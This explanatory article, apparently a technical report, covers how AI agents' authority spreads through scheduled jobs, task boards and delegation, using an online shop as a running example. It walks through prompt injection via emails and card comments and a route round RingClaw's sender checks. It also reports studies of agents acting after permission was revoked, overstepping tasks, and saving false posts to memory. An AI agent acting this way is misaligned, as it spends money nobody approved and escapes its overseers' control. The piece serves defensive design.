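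A job can also belong to a chat instead of a person. Autobot's *Cron & Scheduled Tasks* says that jobs created in conversation belong to the channel and chat they came from, and only that owner can list, update or remove them. This works well for keeping two private chats separate, but in a group chat it seems to make every member, including the supplier, an owner of every job created there.

### Jobs that the agent writes for itself

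The agent can often edit the schedule too. In Hermes, an agent summarising the inbox for Ben could turn the supplier's email about faulty mugs into a Friday refund job with one call to the scheduling tool.

During Ben's session, the supplier's suggestion is only tool output, but on Friday the scheduled job gives it to a new session as the task. That session contains no trace of the email, so even a careful model would have little reason to be suspicious. Levi describes the general danger as one successful injection becoming standing access, because the attacker's text only has to get the agent to install a job, which does the harm later and repeatedly.

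Hermes has some protections, but they would not stop this. It scans prompts for signs of injection, such as hidden characters, and of credential theft whenever someone creates or updates a job, but an instruction to refund some mugs shows none of these signs. It also stops scheduled runs from creating further jobs unless the user allows it, which Nous Research says is to prevent runaway loops. That rule would not apply to Ben's request, because he made it in an ordinary chat. If the user does let scheduled runs create jobs, the new jobs go into the same file as all the others with "no special ownership". Nous Research presents this as a convenience, because people can manage the agent's jobs as if they had created them, but it also means that nobody can tell from the file which jobs a person asked for.

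Hermes reserves one decision for people, whether to move a job to a different model, because Nous Research regards that choice as the user's. The agent can still write the job's prompt, which matters far more in the shop.

One remedy is to limit the new job to the permissions of the person whose request led to it. OpenClaw does something like this when an administrator creates a job through chat, by keeping the caller's ownership and tool restrictions on the job. The Friday job then could not refund more than $200 at a time, which is Ben's limit. It could still pay out $30 for each mug, even though Ben asked only for a summary. The limit reduces what a steered agent can do, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted the job.

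That requires a person to confirm the job before its first run. Hermes can create a job in a paused state with a note that it awaits review, but the job's creator chooses that option, and here that is the agent. The harness would have to pause every job the agent writes and show a person the full prompt, ideally with the text the agent was reading when it wrote the prompt.

### Approving actions before they happen

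In a live chat, Ana can inspect each refund before the agent pays it, but she may be on a train when the scheduled job runs at nine on Monday. As a result, Levi writes, "approval becomes configuration", meaning that the job's author decides once which tools it may use and every later run relies on that decision. For example, users of Claude's desktop app choose a permission mode for each scheduled task that runs on their own computer when they create or edit it.

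Permissions granted like this tend to grow. When a job fails because it lacks access to something, its author adds the access, and nobody removes it afterwards. Levi argues that the problem is worst where cron itself starts a command-line agent. People usually configure such an agent to approve its own tool calls, so it can access everything the user account can, including stored passwords and the keys to other machines. Cron still runs the job with the account's authority, but the program using that authority now reads the day's email before deciding what to do. Levi reports no figures on how common this is.

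Some products handle approvals in scheduled runs differently. Under Netclaw's *Security Model*, the harness immediately refuses any tool that needs approval during a reminder or other unattended run. Google's Gemini Enterprise can pause a scheduled run until the user reviews the proposed action in the chat history. Claude's rules seem to have moved towards pausing as well. An earlier Anthropic guide said that cloud runs had no approval prompts, while the current one refers to runs that stop and wait for the user.

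Refusal is safe but makes the Monday job useless if every refund needs approval. Pausing keeps a person involved, but a customer might wait until Tuesday for a refund. For the shop, it is probably best to let the job pay small refunds within a fixed limit and prepare larger ones for Ana to approve. Levi recommends drafts for much the same reason, and thinks a review is worth having even when the reviewer wrote the job, because the reviewer then sees what the run is about to do, which Ana could not have known when she approved the prompt in March.

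### RingClaw's ban on scheduled actions

RingClaw, which connects AI agents to the business chat service RingCentral, withholds some powers altogether when a prompt has no sender. In an ordinary chat, the agent's reply can include an action block, which is structured text that RingClaw turns into a message, note, task, calendar event or card. If the action is aimed at another chat, RingClaw checks who sent the original request. If the sender is not trusted, RingClaw acts in the chat where the request arrived instead. If the sender is the owner, RingClaw first sends a notice to the owner's private chat, and cancels the action if the notice does not get through.

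A scheduled job has no sender to check. RingClaw's *Cron (Scheduled Tasks)* gives this as the reason RingClaw never executes action blocks in scheduled replies. RingClaw posts the whole reply, including any action block, as plain text. If Ana's Monday job ended with an action block to create a follow-up task for Ben, the channel would show the block's text and Ben would get no task.

The ban is broader than its stated reason requires. The check is about messages to other chats, but the ban also covers notes in the job's own chat, even though RingClaw lets any permitted sender create such a note through the agent. As a workaround, RingClaw suggests having the prompt tell the agent to write a task command in its reply, in a chat whose members are comfortable with that. This restores some of the lost function, but it relies on the members' general goodwill instead of a check on the sender.

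It is also only partly true that there is no person to check, because each job has a creator. According to RingClaw's *Security*, only the owner can create a scheduled job in a group chat. The same applies in private chats if the owner has connected an additional RingCentral app that identifies the owner. Without that app, any trusted sender can create jobs in their own private chat. RingClaw could therefore save the creator's account with the job and check it at each run. That would restore most of the actions the ban blocks, but it would also let a job that had just read a malicious email send messages on the owner's authority. The ban blocks such messages whatever the model has read, which is a good reason to keep it for messages to other chats.

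However, the ban does not cover the tools in the agent's own session. If the refund tool were one of these, a scheduled run could still pay $280 but could not create a note about it. For agents connected through one common protocol, RingClaw approves tool requests automatically and lets the agent open a terminal and run any command. According to RingClaw, anyone who can read a certain token file on the machine can also send messages to any chat, bypassing the checks on senders. A scheduled agent with a terminal could presumably read that file and send a message that the ban was meant to stop.

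## How far an earlier instruction reaches: scope, expiry and revocation

RingClaw's ban applies equally to a prompt the owner wrote yesterday and one from two years ago. A shop that wants its agent to pay refunds overnight has to decide how long an instruction remains valid, and for what. A standing authorisation is permission, given once, for an agent to take later actions without asking again. It has to specify which actions it covers, which conditions it assumes, how long it lasts and who can withdraw it.

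Suppose Ben sets up a job that runs at two every morning and refunds customers whose goods arrived broken, up to $200 an order. About ten orders qualify each night, at $30 each on average. His prompt describes the actions fairly well. It has no end date, so it presumably lasts until Ben or Ana deletes it. Its weak point is that Ben did not write down the conditions he took for granted: that he would still work at the shop with a $200 limit, that the shop would still refund broken goods, and that about ten orders would qualify each night.

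### Four changes

If Ben leaves, the job should stop until someone else with permission adopts it. The customers may still deserve their refunds, but the instruction no longer has the backing of anyone entitled to order them. If Ana had approved the job as the shop's own practice, Ben's departure would not affect its authority.

If Ana cuts Ben's refund limit to $50, a job he scheduled earlier can still refund a $30 mug but should hold back the refund on a $120 teapot. Ana may have been thinking only of Ben's future requests, but a job that relies on his permission should not be able to do more than he can. Otherwise, he could keep his old limit by scheduling the work before the cut.

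A change of refund policy is harder to detect. Suppose the shop decides to send replacements instead of refunds. Ben is still allowed to refund up to $200, so the records of his permissions don't change, but the reason for his instruction no longer applies.

When order volume grows tenfold, even the policy stays the same. Each refund is within Ben's limit and follows the rules, but the job now pays out $3,000 a night instead of $300. The shop may be doing well, or customers may have discovered that nobody looks at the claims. Ben never said how much the agent could spend in total.

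### Between the check and the payment

Suppose the harness can look up Ben's current position and limit in the staff directory. It could do this when he creates the job, when each run starts, or just before each refund.

| Change | Check at creation | Check at the start of a run | Check at each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves | Misses it | Catches it if he left before the run | Catches it, even during the run |
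| His limit falls to $50 | Misses it | Catches it if it fell before the run | Catches it, even during the run |
| The refund policy changes | Misses it | Catches it only if the job names the policy it relies on | The same, but also during the run |
| Volume grows tenfold | Misses it, though Ben could set a nightly total in advance | Catches it if the harness first counts the orders due | Catches it only with a running total |

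Inkeep's check before every run would stop the job after Ben lost access to the project, but it would not detect a lower refund limit.

Even if the harness checks a limit at the start of a run, the limit can change before the agent acts. If the harness confirms Ben's limit at 2:00 and Ana cuts it at 2:04, the agent may still pay $120 at 2:06 under the old limit. Programmers call this problem time of check to time of use. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps the file for a link to a different one before the program opens it. The delay in that case is usually a fraction of a second, but an agent can spend minutes reading and planning between the check and the action, and an approval may wait in a queue for hours.

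*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something that the approval it had been given did not cover. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, so better timing would not have helped. The product did more than the approval allowed, such as running the approved program with different arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

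### What models do when permission changes midway

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes on their own. In 18 tasks, an agent read some records, prepared an update and wrote it to a service. Its system prompt allowed the update only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool to look up the current status. Each model faced 36 such changes in each setup. The table shows in how many runs it completed the task without authority.

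| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused many of its runs as possible cyber misuse.

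The first column makes the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, checking the records again would have revealed it, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Gemma in 13. The notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when a model used it, which GPT nearly always did and Sonnet did in a third of its runs. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the write together with the preparation, so the notice came too late.

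For Ben's job, this suggests that when Ana changes his limit, the harness should put that fact into any session already running rather than rely on the agent to ask.

In the longer coding tasks, each agent had to fix an old bug in a software library, test the fix and publish it. The experiment silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published 12 times, all without authority. All the code passed its tests, so a project that measured only whether the software worked would have counted 12 successes. When the service also checked the permission, it refused every revoked publication and allowed all 12 in runs with no revocation. After being refused, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped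 in the other. The release instructions had told them about staging, so this is evidence that agents can follow a stated fallback, but it doesn't show whether they would find one themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

### A check inside the payment

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service which makes the change should check authority in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. He calls this commit-time authorisation. Let *c* be the exact action, such as refunding $30 on order 1182, and let 𝒞 be the set of justifications offered for it. Leaving aside the checks on format and signatures, the service may act if

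$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\ \mathrm{Live}(g_J,c) \wedge \mathrm{Current}(P_J) \wedge \mathrm{Ready}(O_J) \wedge \mathrm{Bound}(b_J,c) \wedge \mathrm{Eligible}(e_J) \wedge \mathrm{Coherent}(J)$$

In words, at least one justification *J* must contain a permission *g* that is still in force for this action, facts *P* that are still true, and earlier steps *O* that have finished. The request must match what the permission covers (*b*), and the run must not have been cancelled (*e*).

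The last term requires all this evidence to belong to the same permission. Suppose Ana approves a refund under the old policy, approves it again under the new one, and then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. A tool that checked each item separately would find a live approval (the first) and a current policy (from the second), so it would pay the refund even though Ana has no live approval under the new policy.

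A standing rule can meet these conditions if the service that issued it derives a fresh permission for each exact action. The staff directory would give Ben's job permission to refund $30 on order 1182, then a separate permission for the next order, as long as his rule still covered them, rather than a general licence to refund. This handles both his departure and the lowering of his limit. The policy and the nightly total are checked only if someone has listed them in the rules, because the guarantee does not cover facts that the rules omit.

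The staff directory and the payment company keep separate records, so no single operation can cover both. For such cases Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and expires after a short time. In 300 test runs, rechecking both services before the write did not stop changes that lost their approval just after the check, but the reservation did. A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if Ana revokes the underlying permission in the meantime, so a small gap remains. The tests mostly used windows of 0.1 to 10 seconds, much shorter than six minutes.

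The proposed monitor adds a negligible delay, averaging less than a millisecond more than a simpler authoriser using the same rules, on an operation that took around 50 milliseconds. Lost work can matter more. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first change had altered the version on which their permissions depended. Someone also has to decide which facts matter and write the code that fetches each one from its owner.

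### When the agent reads too much into the task

A refund tool can enforce Ben's limit, but it cannot detect when the agent has read more into his prompt than he meant. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do this when nothing prevents them. It describes each task by its instruction, a list of outcomes that would complete it, and a list of actions outside it. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting to the forum from the user's account is outside the task, so an agent that posts has exceeded its authority even if it also finds the right fix.

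In the benchmark, a language model plays the user, a busy professional who does not watch the work and replies only when the agent contacts them. This simulated user approves proposals within the task and refuses those outside it, but never mentions the boundary unprompted. The benchmark does not test a user who would not reply at all, such as Ben at two in the morning.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran each with four models in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded the task in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures such as a tempting shortcut led agents to exceed the task more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). One of these pressures, an expired instruction in the agent's memory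 that still seems to apply, is close to Ben's situation. However, the results combine it with other pressures.

The one-in-five figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks come from cases in which agents had already overstepped. Runs also lasted only about five minutes, so the study provides little direct evidence about jobs that continue for months. Repetition seems to add risk, which matters for Ben's job because it runs about thirty times a month. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, agents completed 75.7% of single runs without overstepping, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the task and configuration pairs.

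### The law of agency

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules on how far an earlier instruction to a human agent reaches. An agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. Authority is therefore judged when the agent acts, as in commit-time authorisation, so an agent acting in June cannot rely on a belief that was reasonable only in March.

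An agent's authority can also cover acts that the instruction doesn't mention. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, extends authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent with an urgent job and no instructions about how to do it probably has implied authority to use an expensive courier. Ben's agent could similarly look at a customer's photograph of a broken mug, though his prompt never mentions photographs.

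Actual authority can end by agreement, by revocation, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. Ben's departure resembles an agreed end, and the lower limit resembles a partial revocation. The new policy and the tenfold volume are changes of circumstance, which the law can take into account even if nobody listed them in advance. That is an advantage over a software check, but it depends on the agent noticing the change. A clerk would notice that the pile of claims had grown, but a job that starts each night in a fresh session has nothing to compare that night's hundred orders with.

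Under the Restatement, revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so a clerk who paid $120 at 2:06 without knowing about the new limit would have acted with authority. Santos-Grueiro counts the same payment as unauthorised. The legal rule is fair to a clerk who could not have known, but that concern doesn't apply to a refund tool, which can check the current record. The shop therefore has good reason to adopt the stricter standard.

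The comparison is more useful where outsiders are involved. Ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe the agent still acts for the principal. If Ana tells the agent to stop but leaves her key working, the payment company will keep paying, so she also has to cancel the key or tell the company.

This is only an analogy, because American common law does not recognise software as an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though some scholars dispute this. On the Restatement's view, the agent's reasonable beliefs have no legal standing, and the shop cannot blame the software for disloyalty. The shop has to decide when a standing authorisation ends and build that into the system.

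### Asking again without asking every time

Asking for an authorisation again keeps it current, but can defeat the purpose of automation. If Ben had to approve each refund, he might as well pay the refunds by hand. He would get about 300 requests a month and would probably stop reading them.

Some evidence suggests that asking the user helps. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded the task in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. This is only an association, since more careful agents may ask more. The simulated user also never got tired and always knew the right answer. Even if asking helps, leaving the agent to choose when to ask seems unwise. In 313 of the runs that exceeded the task, the agent contacted the user at some point, but in 214 of these it did so only after overstepping.

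An expiry date takes much less attention. If the job lapses every 30 days unless someone renews it, Ben answers twelve questions a year. But expiry is crude, because if a policy changes the day after a renewal, the job keeps following the old one for almost a month.

Narrow limits reduce what that month can cost. At the tenfold volume, an uncapped job would pay out $90,000 in 30 nights. A cap of $500 a night would limit the total to $15,000 and still cover the usual $300 a night. But some customers with genuine claims would have to wait for a person to raise the cap.

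The best reply to the objection is to record the conditions and ask only when one of them changes. Ben's job could record his position at the shop, his limit, the version of the refund policy and the expected nightly total. On most nights nothing would have changed, and the job would run without asking anyone. The conditions have to be specific, though. If the job stopped whenever anyone edited the policy document, correcting a comma would delay that night's refunds. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks tied to the facts behind each action allowed all nine harmless cases to proceed, while checks that reacted to any change in the service blocked all nine.

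The job also needs to specify who should answer when a condition fails. If Ben's limit has fallen or he has left, he can no longer give confirmation, so the question should go to Ana.

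## Background workers and task boards: prompts passed from one agent to another

Unlike Ben's nightly job, which runs on a single prompt he wrote himself, a card on a task board can have many authors, because people and agents add to it until a worker picks it up, and sometimes afterwards. According to Nous Research's *Kanban*, the board built into Hermes suits work that passes between agents, has to survive a restart or may need a person's answer. The system can lose the record of who asked for what at each hand-off.

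### One card on the Hermes board

The board is a database file on the computer that runs Hermes, and each card is a row in it. Agents called profiles work on the cards. Each profile is a named configuration with its own settings, memory and credentials. Suppose the shop has a profile called desk, which talks to people in the channel and hands out work, and another called refunds, which holds Ana's payment key. The steps below also draw on Nous Research's *Kanban worker lanes*.

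1. Ana asks desk to refund $40 on order 1182 because the mug arrived broken. Desk calls a tool that creates a card with a title, a body and an assignee, here refunds.
2. People and other agents add comments to the card.
3. Every 60 seconds the dispatcher, a loop inside the gateway, looks for cards that are ready. It claims this one and starts the refunds profile as a new process, with a prompt and the card's number.
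4. The worker calls a tool that returns the card's title and body, notes on earlier attempts, the results of any parent cards and the whole comment thread.
5. The worker does the job, then marks the card complete with a summary, asks for a review, or blocks the card with a question for a person.

The starting prompt presumably arrives as a user message, but the card arrives as tool output, which models should trust least. Hermes compensates by telling the worker in the system prompt that it has been assigned this card and should begin by reading it. That instruction applies to everything the tool returns, including Ana's request and later comments.

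Nous Research's *Kanban Worker*, a longer set of worker instructions, forbids workers to modify files outside their own folder "unless the task body says to", so anyone who can edit a card's body can lift the ban. It also tells a worker returning to a blocked card to expect the answer in the comments. If the refunds worker had stopped to ask whether it could pay a large claim, it might have taken a comment from almost anyone as approval. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *kanban-worker* (2026), an outside security audit of these instructions, rated them safe overall but flagged the comments and earlier summaries as a route for prompt injection. It found nothing in the instructions that separates guidance from untrusted text.

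### Who wrote what, and who could have

Hermes keeps some record of authorship, but with gaps.

| Part of the card | What the documented record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The profile that created the card, or a label for the automatic decomposer | The person who asked for it |
| Edits to the title or body | Which fields changed | Who changed them |
| Comments | An author name, which for a worker is its profile | Where the author got the text |
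| Results of parent cards | The finished worker's summary and data, word for word | Which person or comment each part came from |

The automatic decomposer is a language model that splits rough ideas into smaller cards. It runs by default on every card in the rough-ideas column, so a worker may receive a card body that no person has written or read. The author name on a comment is also weak evidence of who wrote it, because the command line has an option for setting the name and Nous Research mentions no check on what people enter.

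Many people and programs can write to the board. Agents with the board's tools can create cards, and a worker may comment on cards other than its own. People can use the command line, a web dashboard or commands in any chat platform that the gateway serves. Nous Research says in one place that the dashboard requires a session token and in another that it is open to any program on the computer. Hermes blocks changes to the board by programs that a worker starts, but Nous Research calls this protection "cooperative" and warns that it won't stop code that opens the database directly.

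Each profile has its own credential, so whoever assigns a card also chooses which credential is used for it. If someone assigns a card to the refunds profile, the agent working on it uses Ana's key.

All this is reasonable in the setting Nous Research designed for, where one person owns the computer and every profile on it. On Ana's laptop, every author on the board would be Ana or one of her agents. The shop's channel adds text from people with fewer permissions than she has, or none.

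### How a suggestion gains authority

Suppose the supplier writes in the channel that the whole batch was faulty and that the buyers of orders 1183 to 1190 deserve refunds too. Desk copies the message to Ana's card as a comment.

| Where the text is | What it contains | Who seems to be behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The channel | A suggestion to refund eight more orders | A guest |
| The card's comments | A note that eight more orders need refunds | Desk, a fellow agent |
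| The worker's summary | A report that it refunded nine orders as requested | Refunds, describing finished work |
| A follow-up card to notify the customers | The same summary, as the result of the parent card | An approved and completed task |

The worker should have refunded order 1182 and asked Ana about the other eight. Those refunds cost $320, at $40 each, and nobody with permission had approved them.

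In general terms, a system stores text from a source with little authority and later delivers it in a position that carries more. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that source *s* may order, and *R*(*p*) the set of actions that a reader will take because of text in position *p*. The delivery is unsafe when

$$R(p) \not\subseteq A(s)$$

For the supplier, *A*(*s*) is empty, so its text is unsafe in any position where it can cause a refund. The exception is text that someone with permission has endorsed along the way, as Ana did when she pasted in Cleo's note and added "please do this".

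This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. The supplier may be right about the batch, desk may copy the message accurately, and the worker may rank its inputs as its developers intended.

When a Hermes worker finishes a card that someone created from a chat, the gateway by default generates an inbound message that starts a new turn for the agent in that chat. The message can contain the worker's summary, so Desk could receive the supplier's idea again, this time in a message that looks like one from a person.

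### Messages between OpenClaw sessions

In OpenClaw, a similar failure led to a security advisory. One session of an OpenClaw agent can send a prompt to another, for example to delegate part of a task. GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) explains that OpenClaw saved these prompts as ordinary user messages with no record of where they came from. Neither the receiving session nor any program that read the transcript later could distinguish them from a person's requests.

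The flaw affected all versions up to 2026.2.12, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.2.13. GitHub rates its severity as high. Since the fix, a routed prompt carries a structured field that marks it as coming from another session. OpenClaw saves this field with the message, and the code that reads transcripts and writes memories takes it into account. The harness also adds a visible marker when it rebuilds the model's input. The prompt's role is still "user", for compatibility with model providers. GitHub advised anyone who couldn't update to restrict messages between sessions and not to treat the role alone as proof of authority.

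The new field prevents one session from being mistaken for a person, but GitHub describes it as recording only the kind of source. If a session sends a refund request, the refund tool still has to check whether the request originated with Ana or the supplier.

OpenClaw's background processes had a related problem. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), OpenClaw could put output from less trusted processes into trusted events labelled as coming from the system, where the text could influence later turns. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists another flaw that let session tools reach more sessions than some operators of shared agents intended. Its entry describes the risk as generally low for people who run a single agent.

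When one Claude session messages another, the receiving session applies its own permission rules to whatever the message asks for, so the message can't grant it new permissions. Anthropic also instructs Claude never to ask another session for an action that its own session has blocked. If the receiving session is already allowed to pay refunds, only this instruction stops a more restricted session from asking it to pay one.

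### Background reading that becomes memory

Text can also gain authority when nobody delegates a task. Because OpenClaw's heartbeats share the user's session by default, what the agent reads in the background can end up in its memory as if it were established knowledge. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens.

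The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted nine false posts there. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. None of the posts contained instructions for agents. Five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats and then received a related task from the user.

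In the first test, the task came in the same session. When a moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed, the false claim misled the agent configured as sceptical in 16.7% of runs and the one configured as bold in 61.1%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. Giving the agents web search made little difference, partly because they could choose not to use it.

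The other tests started a new session before the task, so the claim could affect the answer only if the agent had saved it to long-term memory. The table shows results without web search, first when the heartbeat sent the agent to the false post and then when that post was one of 20.

| What the user said about saving | Saved, direct exposure | Misled, direct exposure | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled, one post in 20 |
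|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The users in these tests made an ordinary request to keep what was useful, and didn't know that the false post was in the session. The conditions in the last two columns are closer to normal browsing, and the effect there was much weaker. Web search reduced the highest rates of misleading answers from 75.6% to 42.2% and from 17.8% to 11.1%.

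The exact rates are uncertain. Each condition had only 45 combinations of agent and post (five agents, nine posts), which may be why a direct instruction led to fewer saves than a polite request in the diluted test. Every agent used the same model, which was also used to judge the answers, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. The OpenClaw version tested dates from January 2026. A later update removes heartbeats from the transcript if they had nothing to report, but other background reading can still enter the shared session.

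The study did not include task boards, but a worker with long-term memory could plausibly carry the supplier's claim from one card to the next. If several agents repeated the claim in their comments, the repetition might look like agreement.

### A list of tools is not a permission check

The shop would lose less money to these mistakes if its refund tool checked every request. Agent frameworks, the libraries that programmers use to build agents, tend to leave that check to the programmer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let programmers choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model has supplied, such as the amount or the account to pay. An agent with a refund tool can therefore easily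 become a confused deputy.

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a program called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools and makes its decisions without a language model. ScopeGate checks whether the policy lists the tool, whether restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, whether the amount is within a ceiling, and whether the call carries a required key that guards against accidental repeats. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. People must write the policy with no model involved at any stage, because a model that had read the supplier's message could write that message into the rules.

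In one test, a simulated model tried to change a merchant's payout account to one that was not on the approved list. LangChain's default code made the change, but ScopeGate blocked it. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read its refusals and try again. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version had accepted an amount that was not a number, so even a simple check can easily fail. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because Mellafe Zuvic tested his own tool with attacks he had devised.

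He also reports that 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group, and he gives no confidence intervals for the averages. The difference matters for task boards because Nous Research recommends a strong model for the agent that plans the work and inexpensive ones for the workers. If the shop followed that advice, the weaker model would have Ana's key.

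ScopeGate does not determine who asked for an action. Its published procedure receives information about the context of a call but uses only the key that prevents repeated calls. If the policy allowed refunds of up to $100 on any order, ScopeGate would approve both Ana's one refund and the supplier's eight.

### Sending the delegation chain with the task

To check who asked, the refund tool needs evidence that does not depend on the card's wording. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program access another on a person's behalf, can supply this evidence through tokens, which are pieces of data that prove a permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020; RFC 8693) defines how a program can swap one token for another that also identifies the program.

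The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the program looks exactly like the person, from delegation, in which the token identifies both the person and the program. The shop's agent impersonates Ana when it uses her key. For Ana's card, delegation could work as follows.

1. Ana signs in, and desk obtains a token that names her as the subject and desk as the actor.
2. The refunds worker sends this token to the shop's authorisation server, with a second token that proves its own identity.
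3. The server checks whether refunds may act for Ana in this way and issues a new token.
4. The worker presents the new token to the refund tool.

The main contents of the final token might look like this.

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "refund-tool",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refunds",
    "act": { "sub": "desk" }
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the tool it is for. The top-level "sub" field names the subject, Ana. The outer "act" field names the current actor, refunds, and the "act" field nested inside it names the previous actor, desk. The server signs the whole token, so the worker cannot replace Ana's name with someone else's.

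Under RFC 8693, the refund tool may base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information, so an auditor could see that the task passed through desk, but the tool should not refuse the task for that reason. The standard also lets the server decide which permissions the new token carries, and the format does not guarantee that they shrink along the chain.

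*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a guarantee. Anyone who holds a permission may pass on a weaker version of it but never a stronger one, and an agent may do only what everyone in its delegation chain may do:

$$P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{Ana}} \cap P_{\text{desk}} \cap P_{\text{refunds}}$$

If Ana may refund any amount and the other two may refund up to $100, refunds under the task are limited to $100. But desk only hands out work and has no need to pay refunds. If it lacks that permission, the intersection contains no refunds and the worker cannot pay any. The shop would have to either give desk a permission it should not use or keep separate records of what an agent may do and what it may pass on.

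Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google described in 2014, can enforce the shrinking without a call to a server at each step. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction *c* and compute a new signature σ from the old one:

$$\sigma_{i+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_i, c_{i+1})$$

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Desk could add "order 1182 only" and give the worker only the new signature. The worker could add further restrictions but could not remove desk's, because that would require the earlier signature.

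On a board like Hermes's, the card should refer to a permission that the server keeps, and the worker should request a short-lived token when it claims the card. If the shop stored the token on the card instead, any profile could read it, and it might expire before the worker started. The server could tie the short-lived token to a secret key that only the worker holds, so that nobody else could use a copy.

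Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, would suit agents. The IETF's Transaction Tokens specification gives each request a short-lived token that services pass along as they handle the request. The token can include transaction details that later services must not change, such as the order number and the amount. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a 2025 draft, would let an application name the specific agent when it asks Ana for consent. *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, another 2025 draft, identifies the agent separately from the person it acts for, and lets an agent that works on its own leave out the person. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

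### Which sentence caused the refund

A delegation token can prove that Ana delegated a task to desk and that desk passed it to refunds, but not which sentence on the card led the worker to pay. If the worker refunds all nine orders under one general token, the log will accurately record nine identical chains from Ana to refunds, even though Ana asked for only one of the refunds.

If each comment were signed, the supplier's signature would prove who made the suggestion, and the harness could use it to keep the comment out of the worker's input. But once the worker has read the comment, no signature can separate the comment's influence from that of Ana's request.

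The shop can avoid part of the problem by limiting the worker's permission to a $40 refund on order 1182. The other eight refunds would then fail, whatever the worker had read. Ordinary code should set that limit from Ana's confirmed request. If desk set the limit after reading the supplier's message, desk might ask for permission to refund all nine orders, and Ana's permissions would cover them.

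Limits this narrow are possible only when Ana knows in advance what she wants. If she asks the agent to deal with this week's broken mugs, the worker has to decide which orders qualify, and the supplier's information about the batch is relevant to that decision. The worker can then draft the refunds for Ana to approve, as with the larger refunds in her Monday job.

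## Group chats in which the sender cannot be told

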